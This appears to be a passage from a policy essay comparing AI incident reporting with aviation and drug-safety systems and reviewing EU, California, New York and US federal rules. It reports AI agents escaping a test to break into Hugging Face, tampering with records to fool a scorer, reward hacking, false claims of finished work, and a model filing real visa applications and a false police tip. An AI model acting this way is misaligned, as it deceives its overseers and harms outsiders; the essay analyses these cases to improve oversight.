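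Models will probably be bad at concealment before they are good at it. The Observatory's collection of false claims about saved files and finished repairs fits this idea, as does the agent whose invented identities failed to persuade the open-source maintainer. IST notes that earlier OpenAI models had run into the same barrier as the agents in the July attack and given up. If dangerous abilities develop gradually, and millions of people use each version, somebody should see a failed attempt before a successful one. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* reports that one advocacy group called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" because it was serious enough to demand attention, but the damage appears to have been limited.

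If a model misbehaves 1,000 times and hides it 99% of the time, about ten attempts will be visible, and the chance that all 1,000 stay hidden is less than 1 in 20,000. A company that read every log carefully would almost certainly find something. But if volunteers report only one visible attempt in 100, the expected number of reports is 0.1, and there is a 90% chance that nobody reports anything.

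According to Forlini, the agents in the July attack tampered with records of their own actions so that an automatic scorer would accept their answers as legitimate. The tampering did not stop METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, from later working out what had happened, using about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. But no outsider could have described the plan until OpenAI handed over the transcripts.

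The reply is weaker when developers correct the failures they see. If a model has learned 90 kinds of cheating that its developer can detect and 10 that the developer cannot, removing the 90 may reduce reports almost to zero while the 10 remain. Reward hacks are ways for a model to earn its training reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI says it has patched a vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that claim does not cover any it has missed.

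Training can also reinforce cheating that nobody catches. Axios describes an example from OpenAI's investigation in which a model that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a security flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward. If developers penalise the cheating they notice and unknowingly reward the rest, later models may have fewer obvious bad habits for users to report and more that are hard to see. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. Not every comparison between models fits this pattern. In Anthropic's three cases, only the newest model stopped after recognising that its target was real, though Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from so few incidents.

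Early, clumsy attempts also help only if the people who see them understand what they might lead to. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and found that agents had reached the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents using the board to move through the company's network. They decided the test could continue, and two weeks later the agents were inside Hugging Face.

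## From a warning to a correction

OpenAI's staff saw the June alarm in time and had the power to stop the test, but usually the person who notices a danger can't remove it. A pilot can't redraw a chart and a doctor can't rewrite a drug's label, so their reports help only if they reach somebody who can and who acts on them. Aviation collects such reports better than most fields, yet people have still died after clear warnings.

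### A chart, an airliner and a helicopter route

TWA Flight 514, the airliner that hit a Virginia mountain in 1974, had descended to 1,800 feet where the safe minimum was 3,400. A United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain earlier and blamed an ambiguous approach chart. NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) recounts that United told its own pilots and the FAA, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA had also known for several years that people misinterpreted air traffic terms, according to the accident findings quoted in its *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*. After the crash, the FAA required controllers to state altitude limits on approaches like Flight 514's, ordered airlines to install ground-proximity alarms, and set up ASRS.

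Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could therefore report problems to ASRS. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people, after automatic software called MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for the same reason the following March, killing 157. Journalists then found ASRS reports about the MAX that pilots had filed before the second crash. In two of them, according to Fortune (2019), the plane suddenly tilted down soon after the pilots switched on the autopilot.

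These apparent warnings probably described a different problem, because MCAS works only when the autopilot is off, as Talking Points Memo's *Pilots Have Reported Issues In US With New Boeing Jet* explains. A complaint from November 2018 was more relevant. In it, a captain called it "unconscionable" to let pilots fly the MAX without adequate training or full information about how its systems differed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). An FAA spokesman responded that the reports had gone directly to NASA.

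But the FAA already knew about the danger. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, it issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond to the fault, and in December its analysts estimated that, without a repair, the fault could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded them only after the second crash. More pilot reports might have strengthened the case for grounding, but the agency already knew the fault could cause more crashes and misjudged how long it could wait.

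An earlier warning had failed because it left out the most important detail. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had kept the same plane under control by adjusting its trim by hand. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the captain told an engineer about three instrument warnings after landing. Indonesian investigators found that the maintenance log did not mention the trim problem, so the next crew had no way to learn about it.

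Far more warnings preceded the collision near Washington's Reagan airport. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was on Route 4, which ran along the river beneath the approach to runway 33. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter at the route's 200-foot altitude limit over the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a plane on the normal glide path.

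The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) sets out what was on record about close encounters between planes and helicopters near the airport:

| Source | Period | Number | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | 18 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 | 2 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | 8 |
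| ASRS | 1988–2024 | 33 | 1 |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 4,681 |
| Radar: within 600 feet sideways and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 210 | 65 |

The 15,214 encounters weren't all dangerous. In some, the helicopter crew may have had the plane in sight and permission to pass it, which radar can't show. But the 210 closest encounters averaged 65 a year, more than three times the number that airline pilots reported. The reports also described several features of the later accident, including approaches to runway 33, helicopters above their altitude limit, and one controller handling both planes and helicopters. In April 2024 a pilot told ASRS about passing about 300 feet above a helicopter that no controller had mentioned, and suggested better separation.

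One common measure made the airport look safer than average. Pilots received commands to climb or descend from cockpit collision alarms on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights there, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the alarms do not issue these commands below about 900 feet, so the measure did not cover the part of the approach where the collision happened.

Many of the people who could have reduced the risk did not have the data. The Army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety, and helicopter operators mostly didn't know that they were setting off alarms in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. The airline had its pilots' reports but not the radar counts. The FAA's air traffic branch had access to nearly all of the data, but its reviewers classified none of the 874 encounters around the airport that its automatic screening flagged between June 2022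 and May 2025 as a near collision. According to Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the reviewers concentrated on whether anybody had broken a rule.

After a near collision in 2013, a working group of the airport's own controllers had recommended moving or removing that part of Route 4. Managers higher up did not adopt the idea, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used the term "hotspots" only for movements on the ground. The FAA removed that part of the route from its charts 44 days after the collision.

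The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to act on such recommendations among the probable causes. It also recommends a public database of close encounters and a process for promptly notifying everyone involved in an encounter. These measures would let more people see the data but wouldn't require the FAA to answer a working group.

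### How NASA sorts reports

When a report reaches ASRS, specialists first read it for hazards. If a hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the people who can deal with it, such as an airport, a manufacturer or the FAA. Analysts merge and anonymise the reports, then add standard codes so that others can search for them in a public database. NASA also discusses safety problems with aviation organisations in a monthly call, publishes lessons in its newsletter and carries out studies on request.

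By 1996 the system had processed more than 338,000 reports and issued more than 2,500 alerts, or about one for every 135 reports. Recent alerts had covered confusing taxiway signs at a Louisiana airport and a failing autopilot part in an early Boeing 747. A single report can be enough for this kind of hazard because someone can go and look at the sign. The danger at Reagan airport was harder to spot in ASRS because it received about one relevant report a year, while it took in 2,568 reports on all subjects in March 1996 alone.

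NASA has to be selective because people stop responding to constant alarms. Homendy cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of the conflict alerts controllers receive are a nuisance. Investigators could hear a conflict alert behind 18 of the controller's radio transmissions from the half-hour before the Potomac collision. If an AI reporting centre forwarded every complaint about a false backup claim, people would soon stop responding to its warnings too.

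NASA cannot order anyone to fix anything. This helps pilots to trust it, but it means that every alert depends on the recipient's judgement.

### From a drug signal to a new label

Drug regulators have that power and use it in steps. In the European Union, once staff have checked the reports behind a suspicious pattern, the country or committee member responsible for the drug has 30 days to decide whether EMA's safety committee should consider it. If so, the pattern is called a "confirmed" signal, although nobody has yet established that the drug causes the reaction.

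The committee compares the reports with clinical trials, studies of patients' records and what scientists know about how the drug works, and it can require the manufacturer to supply more data. It may then recommend no action, closer monitoring, a new warning in the product information or a letter to doctors. For a more serious risk, a formal review can lead regulators to restrict the drug to certain patients or take it off the market.

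Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine went through most of these outcomes in the United States. After the ten-day pause in April 2021, regulators allowed its use again with a warning about the rare clots. In May 2022, after confirming 60 cases, nine of them fatal, they restricted it mainly to adults who could not or would not take another vaccine. A year later, after the remaining American doses had expired, they withdrew the authorisation at the company's request. At each step, officials could match their response to the evidence they had, and they could add a warning before everything was proven.

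### Who must be told about an AI incident

AI has no equivalent of that committee. The public databases can record an incident and draw attention to it, but they can't demand a company's logs or order a repair. Some laws now require developers to tell a public authority, though they cover few of the incidents in the databases. Sidhu and colleagues set out the European and Californian rules and note that New York adopted California's definition:

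| Law | What must be reported | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| California's SB 53, advanced models | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
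| New York's RAISE Act, advanced models | The same events as in California | 72 hours, from January 2027 |

The EU Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

California's law also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from anyone, not only developers. A report must include the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies as a "critical safety incident". The owner of the deleted photographs could describe what happened, but it would not qualify, and few outsiders could explain how a model's deception had raised catastrophic risk. The channel will probably be more useful to employees and researchers than to ordinary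 users.

According to GovAI, California officials said that even the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the threshold. The wording of the law suggests why. The clauses on model weights and loss of control require death or injury, and nobody was killed or hurt. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and the attack caused far less harm than that.

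The clause on deception comes closest to applying, since the agents tampered with records and evaded OpenAI's controls. It exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but lawyers could argue about whether that exemption applies, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills rather than their willingness to deceive OpenAI. It would be harder to show that the deception materially raised catastrophic risk, which the clause also requires. A law with that requirement will miss many incidents that could help prevent a catastrophe.

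GovAI's policy brief proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It would require independent investigations of the most serious cases and specify which data developers must keep. It also proposes more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, which would have helped Hugging Face in July. Legal protection for candid early reports would be tested in a trial. Developers would have to plan repairs, someone would check that the repairs were made, and the lessons would be shared with the whole industry.

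The last proposal addresses the failure at Reagan airport, where many reports led to no repair. It would also fill a gap in Europe. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the July attack, but GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

### Washington's new process

The US federal government began to build its own system in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a series of visa applications submitted by a model. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form during testing. When that form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August. The department processed none of them.

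The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The next day the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

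The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has put in place. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's hidden instructions were the main cause. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The July attack and the visa applications would almost certainly qualify, and neither would need to have caused a death or a billion dollars in damage.

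Developers who follow the guidance would also preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to alter, look for the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. They can share what they learn with the three agencies. The guidance comes much closer than California's definition to what a safety investigator needs. But developers can ignore voluntary guidance, and when Hoefer wrote in November, there was no settled procedure for the disclosure the task force demanded.

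Another of Anthropic's disclosures shows the limits of any deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident. In July a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, which would meet a 15-day limit. By then the police had had the tip for more than two months. A strict reporting deadline therefore also needs some requirement that companies look for incidents.

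### What a developer can still change

A company that runs a model on its own computers has most of a drug regulator's options. It can warn users, remove the model's access to a risky tool, restrict a feature to certain customers or withdraw the model. It can also restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did within days when GPT-4o became too flattering. The change reaches everyone who uses the service, whereas a patient may keep old tablets for years.

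Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer has lost most of this control. It can publish a corrected version and remove the old one from its website, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers or make their owners install the correction. Drug companies can ask pharmacies to return a faulty batch, but someone who wants to misuse a model has good reason to keep the old file and can pass it on.

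Others can still act usefully on reports about such models. Cloud companies can stop offering the faulty version, app makers can replace it, and software makers can fix the weaknesses it exploits. If a downloaded model were powering a computer worm, fixing those weaknesses would probably do more good than any change the model's developer could make. Matias and Zhang therefore argue that incident reporting should cover the whole chain of companies that supply and use a model. They also criticise New York's law for deciding which models to cover by the resources used in training, and would instead consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it has.

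Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, so the most valuable warning is one that arrives before release. Near misses in a developer's own tests are the most likely source of such a warning, but California's law mostly leaves them out.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

The case for compulsory reporting is strongest when the only witness has a reason to keep quiet, as an AI developer often does. A legal duty with penalties gives the developer a reason to report. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, add that relying on voluntary reports in healthcare left incidents out and produced data that researchers could not compare. A legal duty can require every company to report the same details.

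But a legal duty to report has to define which incidents count, and companies may report nothing else. Matias and Zhang warn that New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid incident reporting. If the duty begins only when a company knows about an incident, the easiest way to comply may be to look less carefully for incidents. A list of reportable events will also tend to miss behaviour that nobody imagined when legislators wrote it.

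Voluntary reporting can collect vague worries and near misses that no law describes. Around Reagan airport, airline pilots voluntarily reported about twice as many close calls a year as controllers did under mandatory reporting, although the two groups saw different things and the reports cover different periods. However, the Army's near-miss system was also voluntary, and it held no reports from the area. Army pilots had a form but evidently weren't in the habit of using it.

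AI companies' voluntary arrangements could end up like either of these. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the developers that have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how they use the agreement are unclear. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often, if ever, the companies exchange warnings.

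Dixon and Frase recommend requiring companies to report certain incidents, letting professionals report others voluntarily, and giving the public a simple channel of its own. All reports would include the same basic details, and an independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents. This seems the best of the available designs for AI, because developers, employees and users see different failures and have different reasons for not reporting them. The reports could also go to different places. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examined nine safety-critical industries, treats who receives reports as a separate choice from whether reporting is mandatory. Employees might prefer to report to an independent body like NASA, while developers' mandatory reports could go to a regulator.

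Aviation already had such a mixture before the Potomac collision, and it wasn't enough. The investigating agency for AI would also need access to every channel and a right to a reply to its recommendations. By law, the US Department of Transportation must respond in writing within 90 days to each NTSB recommendation it receives, though it can refuse. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA told the NTSB that it would not require more operators to carry equipment that shows pilots nearby aircraft. The NTSB at least knew who had refused and why, which the controllers who wanted to move Route 4 never learned.
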